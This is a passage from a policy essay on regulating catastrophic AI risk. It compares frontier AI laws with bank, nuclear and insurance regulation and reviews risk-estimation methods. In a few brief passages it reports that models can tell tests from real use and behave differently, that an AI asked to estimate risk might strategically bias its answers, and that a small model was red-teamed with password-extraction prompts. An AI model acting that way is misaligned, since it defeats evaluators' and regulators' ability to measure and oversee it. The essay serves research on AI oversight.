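| Who sets the acceptable level | The developer, though the Commission can object | The developer | Congress, by comparing benefits with risk |
| Looks across firms | The AI Office receives every report but sets no common scenario | Only by compiling incident reports | Mainly through incident reports |
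| Lets a regulator stop a release | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No | Yes, if the risk is imminent |

The first row of the table refutes the simplest version of the claim that regulation neglects catastrophic risks. The middle rows are less reassuring, because the arrangements they describe resemble bank stress testing before 2008, when banks wrote most of their own scenarios. In 2009, American supervisors made banks answer the same question about the same disaster scenario, but nothing in these AI laws requires developers to do so.

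MONITOR and SAFE would change the bottom row because they would let the government refuse a release without first finding an emergency. Under SAFE, the developer would also no longer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### Is the EU's definition too narrow?

The most developed criticism of the EU's definition of systemic risk comes from Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They argue that the Act takes the term from finance but drops most of its meaning. In finance, a systemic risk arises from the connections between institutions, so that one failure leads to others. The Act instead ties it to the capabilities of a single advanced model, which they think contradicts decades of research on how systems fail.

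AI could cause systemic harm at four levels. A single model can fail when very many people depend on it. Several models can fail in the same way at the same time. A model can form a feedback loop with a large online platform. A model can also become part of an institution, such as a court or a bank, and weaken it from inside. The Act deals best with the first level, the failure of a single model.

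In the blackout case, if the six utilities' systems all run on one general-purpose model above the threshold, its developer might be expected to consider a shared failure, although it could reply that bad forecasts are not specific to the most advanced models. If six companies each trained a small model on the same faulty weather data, the same blackout would follow, but no model would come near the threshold of 10^25 operations. Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold can miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure while catching large models that few people rely on.

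The EU AI Act partly closes the gap. The Commission can designate a smaller general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it is very widely used, and the Code of Practice lists interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of such risk. But the Commission cannot designate a weather model, because it is not general-purpose, and a developer knows little about how its rivals' models behave.

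Tying the definition to "the most advanced" models causes another problem, because the most advanced models keep changing. Suppose that a model released in 2026 can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that by 2028 newer models are far better at everything. The old model would be as useful to the novice as before, but its developer could argue that its risks are no longer systemic because it doesn't match the most advanced models.

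Much of the criticism concerns common harms. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the Act's definition covers large-scale discrimination or a flood of false statements from chatbots, because older models cause these too. They think the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, identifies systemic risks better. Their complaint here, that a chapter written with extreme capabilities in mind overlooks widespread, familiar harm, is almost the reverse of the neglect claim. Only their point about interacting systems shows that the Act misses catastrophes.

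### The case for leaving methods open

Defenders of the current laws reply that more detailed rules would be premature. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, made a similar case when endorsing the July FRONTIER Act. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place" would not work.

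The state of the science supports them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists and report no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. OFHEO's stress test shows what happens when a regulator fixes a method too early. If a law had prescribed the AI tests of 2023, developers would now have to run tests that every leading model passes or fails in the same way.

But the argument is about methods, and it doesn't justify letting the developer choose the scenarios and the acceptable level of risk. American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for years before the first large study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. They specified severe accidents and required each applicant to show that its plant could withstand them. Those scenarios had gaps, including the kind of small leak, misread by operators, that began the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Still, the regulators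 were able to set the scenarios and refuse a licence without being able to estimate probabilities.

A regulator can also write new scenarios every year, as the Federal Reserve does, which is much easier than amending a statute. If AI laws gave this task to an official body, they could let developers choose their methods without also letting them decide which disasters to examine.

### Which version of the claim survives

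The charge that AI regulation omits catastrophic risks is only narrowly true of the frontier laws. They name weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Code of Practice requires developers to look for risks beyond those. They mostly leave out catastrophes caused by ordinary systems failing together, by specialised models or by trading. Other regulators are responsible for some of these, but neither these laws nor other regulators cover the six-utility blackout, because the forecasting company does not have to disclose who its customers are and no frontier law applies to its product.

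Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. A developer could stop training just short of 10^26 operations, or build several specialised models instead of one general model. This would be hard to detect, since California does not require anyone to report a model below its threshold. The incentive looks weak for the largest developers, because their advantage lies in having the most capable models and complying costs very little compared with training one.

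Discounting is the form of neglect that these laws do least to prevent, because they make developers consider a catastrophe but let them decide how much weight to give it. Unlike providers of high-risk systems, these developers already have to produce assessments, so outsiders can begin to check whether a rare disaster ever changes a decision. The text of the law doesn't settle this, because a developer that considered a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic acceptable could say so in its framework, publish and follow that framework, and comply with SB 53.

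## How far does the comparison between banks and AI developers hold?

Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI, according to the trade publication Verdict. The comparison between banks and AI developers explains well why firms understate their risks. It is less useful for finding remedies, because the main bank rules depend on frequent losses that supervisors can count and on shareholders' money to cover them.

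### Firms that supply their own risk estimates

Banks and AI developers both know more about their risks than their regulators do, so regulators have to rely on the firms' own estimates. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills warns that AI companies also have far more technical expertise than governments and pay much better.

In 2007 large German banks began moving their loans to a system in which a bank's own estimate of a borrower's chance of default determined how much capital the bank had to hold. They moved one portfolio at a time, so two banks could lend to the same company when only one of them would save capital by reporting a low estimate. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared such pairs and found that, for the same borrower in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that did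 not. Yet banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. If regulators had used actual default rates, the capital required under the new system would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

Trading desks behaved similarly. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined Value-at-Risk (VaR) reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its VaR on 1.17 more days in the following quarter, compared with an overall average of 0.54 days a quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable reports.

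An AI developer has much the same incentive, because a test showing that its model has a dangerous capability may force it to pay for safeguards or delay a release. This does not prove that developers skew their results, but if they did, AI regulators would find it harder to detect than bank supervisors would. The researchers caught the banks largely by comparing estimates with actual defaults and trading losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to compare a developer's estimates with.

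Competition can also discourage caution in both industries. A bank that avoided mortgage securities in 2006 earned less than its rivals until the crash. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it expects its rivals to exploit any caution. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks this applies mainly to rare disasters. Customers dislike a chatbot that often invents facts, so competition pushes developers to fix that problem, but few customers will choose a product because it is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

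The comparison is weaker for risks that spread between firms. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works on several companies' systems because they have similar designs. Developers also share cloud providers, training data and testing tools, much as banks held the same assets and used similar risk models. But banks also bring one another down through unpaid debts and forced sales. A failed AI company does not usually leave its rivals with losses, and they may gain its customers. Mehta acknowledges that supervisors needed decades of reports to measure the connections between banks and that AI regulators have no equivalent data.

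### Data, speed and attackers

Bank supervisors have more data on losses than AI regulators do, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. *How AI Challenges Prudential Regulation* (Wang, 2024) explains that a bank with thousands of loans can estimate its losses and how uncertain the estimate is, because errors on individual loans tend to average out. Nobody can do this for a destructive earthquake in Tokyo. Banking has the same difficulty with its own worst cases, since financial crises are infrequent and each is unique, as *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) notes. Bank supervisors therefore have plenty of data on ordinary losses and little on extreme ones. They still have centuries of crises to study, whereas AI regulators have no past catastrophes to learn from.

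Supervisors can also audit a bank's accounts, in which assets must equal debts plus capital. Mehta points out that there is no such accounting identity for an AI model's capabilities, and that no market continuously reprices the danger a developer poses. A developer's share price would not fully reflect that danger, because shareholders have no financial reason to care about harm beyond what the company can pay.

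AI also changes faster than banking. Mehta measures AI's cycles in weeks to quarters and bank lending's in years. American banks still use VaR to calculate their trading capital, 14 years after the Basel Committee first proposed replacing it. An AI rule that took as long would apply to models very different from the ones regulators had studied.

Most borrowers who default cannot pay, but some AI harms come from people who look for gaps in the safeguards, as terrorists do when choosing a target. A low rate of past misuse is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt. Models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

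### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

Bank capital absorbs losses, and it gives shareholders something to lose, which encourages caution. It can absorb the losses because they are financial and because a bank cannot lose more on its loans and bonds than it paid for them. The harm an AI company can cause is not limited by the company's size in this way, and it can include deaths, which money cannot reverse.

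When a bank's capital runs out, a central bank can lend to it, or a government can recapitalise it. Mehta notes that no equivalent rescue exists once a dangerous AI system has spread. A government could save the developer, but that would not stop a pandemic. A developer that expected to be saved would also have less reason to be careful.

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, like the forecasting company in the blackout example, is "judgment-proof". In the original analysis, Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The same happens to a company worth $100 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm. Let x be its yearly spending on safety, p(x) the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L the harm and W the company's worth. The best level of spending for society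 minimises

x + p(x) × L

A company that cares only about its average costs, and is worth less than L, instead minimises

x + p(x) × W

Suppose that doubling a company's annual safety budget, x, halves the risk of a catastrophe, and that spending $1 billion a year reduces the risk to 1 in 1,000. The risk is then p(x) = $1 million / x. If the company would lose W in a catastrophe, its cheapest choice is x = √($1 million × W). It would spend the same if the possible harm were $10 trillion, because its own loss would still be W.

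| Company's worth | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | 1 in 100 |
| $100 billion | $316 million | 1 in 316 |
| $300 billion | $548 million | 1 in 548 |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The company worth $100 billion spends about a third of what it should, and the risk is about three times as high as it should be.

The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes the company pay only if it took too little care. If courts required $1 billion of safety spending, the company worth $300 billion would comply, because spending $548 million and risking a lawsuit would cost it about $1.1 billion a year on average. The company worth $100 billion would still choose negligence, which would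 cost it only $632 million a year. Courts would also have to decide how much care is enough, which is difficult with a new technology.

Such a company has little reason to buy insurance either. Nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards harm the company would not otherwise have to pay for. Governments can make companies buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, and a minimum-asset rule is the closest equivalent to bank capital. Shavell (2005) cautions in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that these requirements can keep smaller firms out of an industry, and that insurance makes firms less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. The size of the potential harm is a bigger obstacle here. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion, or 2% of the harm in the example.

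Trout works for a company that insures AI, and had recommended compulsory insurance partly to solve the judgment-proof problem (Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). In the later paper, Trout was surprised to conclude that the race for market share matters more. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid $20 billion, although many start-ups could not. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is a good argument against expecting a capital requirement to make AI developers cautious. It is less conclusive about the trillion-dollar case, because Trout considers only harms small enough to insure.

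Friedman proposes that when the responsible developer cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should pay the rest, with the riskier companies paying more. They would then have a reason to watch one another. American nuclear reactor operators have had a similar reason since 1975, because they must share the cost of accidents that exceed their ordinary insurance, but according to Trout they did not police one another effectively until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Ten AI companies worth $100 billion each could in theory cover $1 trillion, but doing so would bankrupt them all, and a catastrophe could cost more. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

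In a post for LawAI, a think tank, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that were near misses. If near misses were ten times as likely as the catastrophe, damages of $90 billion for each one would make up for the $900 billion in damages for the catastrophe that the company could not pay. The proposal fails if no near miss precedes the catastrophe. Even a LawAI commentary that defends the idea calls estimating the size of a risk that never materialised a "formidable epistemic challenge".

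### Which banking lessons carry over

Capital ratios do not transfer well to AI. The developer in the example would need capital of ten times its own worth to cover the harm. Backtesting does not transfer either, because a decade without a catastrophe is likely even if the developer's estimate of the risk is far too low. A developer can backtest its forecasts of common kinds of misuse, but good results would be weak evidence about rare ones. Mehta, who adapts several post-2008 bank rules to AI, acknowledges the objection that buffers and ratios might give only an appearance of rigour. He or she proposes treating the new measures as prototypes and testing them in pilot exercises, which is reasonable as long as nobody relies on them before they have been tested.

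The question of who sets the scenario also applies to AI developers, because it concerns incentives and does not depend on loss data. A regulator could ask every leading developer about the same hypothetical attack, just as American supervisors tested banks against the same hypothetical recession in 2009.

Regulators can also check whether a firm profits from the gap between its measured risk and its real risk. The German researchers compared two banks' estimates for the same borrower, a method that would have worked even if no borrower had defaulted. An AI regulator could have an independent evaluator run the same tests as the developer. One disagreement would not show who was right, but if developers consistently reported less danger than evaluators with nothing to gain, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the developers' figures. The researchers also found that the understatement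 was worse where banks estimated more of the inputs themselves, which is a reason to fix some of the inputs in advance.

### Nuclear power and other models

Some writers think nuclear power is a better model than banking. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel, because a reactor accident, like a misaligned AI system with access to critical infrastructure, could do enormous damage before anyone could intervene. Nuclear rules concentrate on preventing the accident, whereas capital requirements mainly help a bank survive its losses.

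The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes proposals to borrow "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks are below set limits. Other proposals would copy the way the nuclear and aviation industries report and investigate accidents and near misses. But AI models change within months and people can copy them, whereas engineers can test valves and pumps for decades and a reactor stays in one place. Aviation regulators also have records from millions of flights, and even the worst crash harms a limited number of people.

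The nuclear industry's self-policing may be easier to copy. After Three Mile Island, American operators realised that one company's accident could ruin them all, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. Trout explains that operators must belong to the institute to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and that the inspections affect their premiums. The federal regulator can still revoke a licence if this pressure fails. But most operators were local monopolies at the time, so they had less to lose from sharing information with one another than AI developers would.

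Nuclear regulation can also be reduced to paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" behind formal compliance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Choosing the nuclear model would therefore not by itself prevent neglect of catastrophic risks.

Wills emphasises that banking, aviation, nuclear power and drug safety all have supervisors who can see inside a firm and use their judgement about when to intervene. Supervisors of AI companies could read internal documents, question staff, sit in on meetings and delay a release. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this access should be continuous, because periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough in a fast-moving industry.

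On this view, AI regulators should copy bank supervisors' working methods but not their capital formulas. But supervisors also make mistakes. Tarullo (2026) wrote *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* after the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's risk management but did not make the bank correct them in time.

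## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to regulate by?

The most direct evidence that a supervisor could ask an AI developer for is a long run of tests without a failure. The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of what such a run is worth. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

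p = 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A system that failed once in a million uses would still fail 1,000 times a day if people used it a billion times a day.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but attackers search for inputs that fail, and some models behave differently when tested. Even without attackers, the worst failures may be too rare to find. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give an example in which one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of missing these prompts, while ten billion real prompts would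 include about 100 of them. Testers can find more failures by concentrating on prompts likely to cause them, and then correct for the bias in their sample. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

A harmful answer also leads to a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it and succeeds. Testing falls short in aviation too. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so manufacturers work from component failure rates instead. Several groups of researchers have tried something similar for AI.

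### Breaking the catastrophe into steps

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a serious accident. They break the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. The nuclear version relies on failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. A modern AI model does not divide into parts with known failure rates, so assessors start with the system's abilities, its expertise in dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect.

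The assessors take these one at a time and ask what harm would become possible if, say, the system's expertise in biology were as great as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider dangerous things that the system might do well as well as useful things it might do badly. They then write out the chain of events that leads to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the disaster. A simple chain has three steps:

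P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". Tests can provide evidence for individual steps. For example, if testers got around a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could use that result as partial evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

Assessors choose bands instead of exact figures. The workbook has six bands for severity and nine for likelihood, and it looks up each pair in a risk matrix. The likelihood bands run from more than 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion. This scale is much longer than the one the forecasting company used, so the blackout, at 1 in 10,000 a year, would be several bands above the bottom. Team members estimate separately, compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified.

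An estimate becomes more uncertain with each rough probability multiplied into it. Suppose assessors put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 10–100%, the chance that someone misuses it in a given year at 1–10%, and the chance that the misuse kills many people at 0.1–1%. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in a million a year, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 1,000. Three estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of ten therefore give a result uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this uncertainty to cover many risks, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

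The headline figure in the workbook's summary is the highest risk level of any scenario. This prevents a long list of minor risks from diluting a severe one, but it also means the figure doesn't reflect the combined risk. If a system could cause a catastrophe in 30 independent ways, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the overall yearly chance would be about 1 in 330, but the headline figure would be the same as for one of them alone. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the combined risk.

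A more basic weakness is that nobody yet knows whether the estimates are reliable. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the workbook, it was still an early version in its first user tests. They warn that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, and that assessors with a stake in the outcome could seriously distort them.

### Experts and cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has better data than most areas of AI risk, because people already attack computer systems and some of the damage is on record. Jackson and colleagues describe a method, published by the organisation SaferAI in 2025, that starts from this record. The researchers choose representative scenarios by type of attacker, target and method of attack. They use past data to estimate how often such attacks happen without AI, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate how much an AI model would change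 each quantity.

The experts base their answers on the model's scores in two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They might consider how much more often a criminal gang would get past a company's defences with the help of a model that solves half the tasks. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time, which gives a range for the expected damage per year.

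Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind a year, 2% succeed and a success costs $5 million:

1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million a year

If experts think that AI would raise the number of attempts to 1,500, the success rate to 4% and the cost to $6 million, the expected damage becomes

1,500 × 0.04 × $6 million = $360 million a year

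so AI adds $260 million. The calculation also shows which change matters most. Here it is the success rate, whose doubling contributes more than either of the other two changes, so a defender might concentrate on making attacks fail.

SaferAI's researchers applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI helped attackers across the types of attack they modelled. In some cases it made new attacks possible, while in others it let attackers work faster or let less skilled people take part.

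According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose that an attack has five steps, and that experts give each a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But suppose the experts said 50% because they were unsure whether the AI model was very good at hacking, with a 90% chance at every step, or very bad, with a 10% chance. The attack then succeeds about 30% of the time, so an analyst who assumed independence would understate the risk almost tenfold, even with every individual probability right.

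Few experts understand both AI and a field such as hacking, so SaferAI also experimented with using AI models to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues report promising early results, with some simulated estimates closely tracking human ones. But they point out that the method is circular, because it uses AI systems to judge how dangerous similar systems are. A more capable model might also strategically bias its answers.

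The method seems better suited to frequent attacks than to unprecedented ones. An analyst can look up how many ransomware attacks happened last year, but has no comparable baseline for an attack nobody has tried. Even the baseline for ordinary attacks will get harder to find, because few attackers will soon work without AI.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

A regulator may not need a damage estimate if it only wants to know whether the risk has passed the level at which it should act. Jackson and co-authors have proposed using Bayesian networks to determine this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect under every combination of its causes. When new evidence such as a test result arrives, the analyst can update all the connected probabilities.

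Suppose that a regulator orders an audit if the yearly chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack costing more than $1 billion exceeds 10%. Experts put that chance at 20% if a certain model can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and at 2% if it cannot. They think it 20% likely that the model can. The overall chance is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

so there is no audit. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability would pass, but only 10% of those without it. The probability that the model has the ability rises to 69%, and the overall chance of an attack rises to 14%. The regulator orders the audit.

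This procedure is easy to inspect, because anyone who disagrees can point to the number they dispute. It is also sensitive to those numbers. If the experts had said 12% instead of 20% for a capable model, the final result would have been 8.9% and there would have been no audit. No one could tell from experience whether 12% or 20% was right.

Larger networks need far more probability estimates. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 (2^10) probabilities, more than experts can judge carefully. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Value-at-Risk also handles such interactions poorly.

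### Forecasting a model's worst answers

One step in these chains, how often a model gives a dangerous answer, can be estimated more rigorously. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events rarer than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues applied it to language models. Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this method works.

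Testers give each prompt a score for how close the model came to failing on it, even if it did not fail. For example, they can calculate the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, and convert it into the score

s = −ln(−ln p)

On this scale, the highest scores often rise in a nearly straight line as prompts get rarer, so testers can extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test. In the table's invented example, the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

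| Prompts at least this dangerous | Score | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 55% |

A test of 1,000 prompts covers roughly the first three rows, and the testers extrapolate the rest from the line. Even if they had never seen a harmful answer, they would expect the worst prompt in a million to produce one in more than half of attempts.

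The forecast is wrong if the scores stop following the line, for example when real users send a rare kind of prompt that was missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

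A better formula might not help, because a model's behaviour on common prompts may reveal little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that represented real use. Each time, they used the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

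In one experiment, a small language model was told never to reveal a password, then given prompts designed to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so the small set usually contained none. The experiment's training method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecast each cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. The highest chance of a leak also fell enormously, by about as much as it did under ordinary safety training.

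The other main experiment was less decisive. An agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps, which were present in only about 0.15% of the layouts. The new training cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, but training the agent to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a statistical correction to both forecasts, when the factors were 52 and 26.

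A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this in the password experiment when they left out a safeguard against it and kept the same division of the prompts throughout. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A regulator that rewarded accurate forecasts would have to check the level of risk separately.

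Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Their first attempts with real toxic prompts ruined the models' answers, but a gentler version left the answers normal and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 tests. The method also requires a way to measure how close a model came to failing. Testers can calculate the chance that an answer begins with a certain word, but scoring how close a model came to helping start a pandemic is much harder.

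### Dark Speculation

All these methods begin with a scenario that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned with scenarios that nobody has imagined yet, and they propose having some people imagine catastrophes and others estimate their probability.

An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which then carry 5,000 people. Insurance underwriters read the story and estimate how likely such an event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the running total for decision-makers to use, and writes another story. The stories can also suggest precautions.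 For example, if a plot depends on access to a laboratory, someone could interrupt it at that point.

The paper includes a mathematical model of the process. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each kind of catastrophe has a frequency λ and an average loss ξ, so its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who does not speculate systematically still thinks of an imaginable catastrophe with probability π. Compared with the speculative estimate, this analyst's estimate is off by an average of

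(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Hazard B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of it, the estimate is too low by an average of $800 million a year. The analyst also understates how widely losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and it helps less if other people become better at imagining catastrophes without the formal process.

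In the model, the underwriters' errors average out to zero by assumption, so it cannot show that their estimates would be accurate. If they consistently thought hazard B ten times as likely as it was, they would put its expected loss at $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion. Someone who relied on them would overestimate the loss by $9 billion, a larger error than the $1 billion missed by someone who had never thought of the hazard.

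Carpenter and colleagues separate writing disaster stories from estimating their probability partly because writers who spend their days on disasters may come to think them likely. An experienced underwriter can read a story and put its probability close to zero, so the process could reduce excessive fear as well as complacency. This depends on underwriters being more sceptical of the more extreme stories, which Carpenter and colleagues assume.

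The proposal's real-world precedent, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program's Atlanta scenario, required insurers to estimate only what a car bomb would cost them, which they could work out from the buildings and workers they insured in the area. The underwriters in *Dark Speculation* would also have to estimate how often such attacks happen, which is harder because insurers' files don't contain that information.

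Detailed stories create another difficulty because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. For example, the chance of a bomb on one particular corner at 11 o'clock on one particular morning is practically zero. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar events, and it is not obvious where that class ends. The paper leaves open how much detail an underwriter needs.

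Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others. Terrorists could learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that people had not thought to look for. The process also never shows how many catastrophes remain unimagined, and after a hundred stories a government might become too confident that it had covered everything.

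### What the specialists left unsettled

The EU's Code of Practice does not define its "state of the art" methods, and the 22 specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not settle which methods qualify. The resulting paper concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some risks of losing control of AI. Several of its authors helped to develop the methods described above, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

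Validation is the hardest of these. An insurer can check a flood-risk model against records of past floods, but there are no AI catastrophes to check a model against, and the model is meant to help prevent them. Partial checks are possible. Experimenters can measure how much better novices do at a hacking task with AI help than without it, and compare the result with what the experts predicted. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much an error in it would change the result. But even if the result barely changes, the model can still be wrong.

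How much of the risk the models cover is also unknown. Any analysis includes only some of the possible scenarios and counts the risk from the rest as zero, so participants pointed out that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government decide which known danger to work on first, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. Kaplan and Garrick's row labelled "other" would in principle cover the missing scenarios, but the specialists had no objective way to decide when a list of scenarios was long enough.

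A more detailed model does not necessarily help either. It can represent more of what might happen, but it needs more inputs, and many of those will be guesses. Participants doubted that the available data justified the extra complexity. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several simpler models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Analysts can be more confident in the results if they agree, and can look for the assumption responsible if they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share a mistake, as banks' models did before 2008.

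Participants did not settle how often to update a model, but generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision even if none was scheduled. OFHEO's outdated stress test shows the danger of not revising a model.

Some of the specialists wanted developers to build the basic version of the models and outsiders to challenge it. Others liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent groups, although governments can pressure it to play down the risks.

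### Ranges and rankings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI Snake Oil, argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. People who model these risks confirm much of the claim about unreliability. They cannot validate their estimates, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result, and experts disagree widely. A precise figure, such as a 0.7% chance of catastrophe this decade, would deserve very little trust.

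That conclusion does not hold for every decision. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that even a very rough estimate of a catastrophe's probability can be useful if the possible harm is large enough. Their workbook might give a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 a year, as in the earlier example. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a safeguard that halves its probability would prevent expected losses of between $500,000 and $500 million a year.

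| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Worth buying at 1 in a million? | Worth buying at 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $50 million | No | Yes |
| $2 billion | No | No |

The uncertainty affects only the decision about the $50 million safeguard. A government could buy the cheapest safeguard and reject the $2 billion one without knowing where in the range the true probability lies. This works only if the range contains the true probability. If that probability were 1 in 100, even the $2 billion safeguard would be worth buying.

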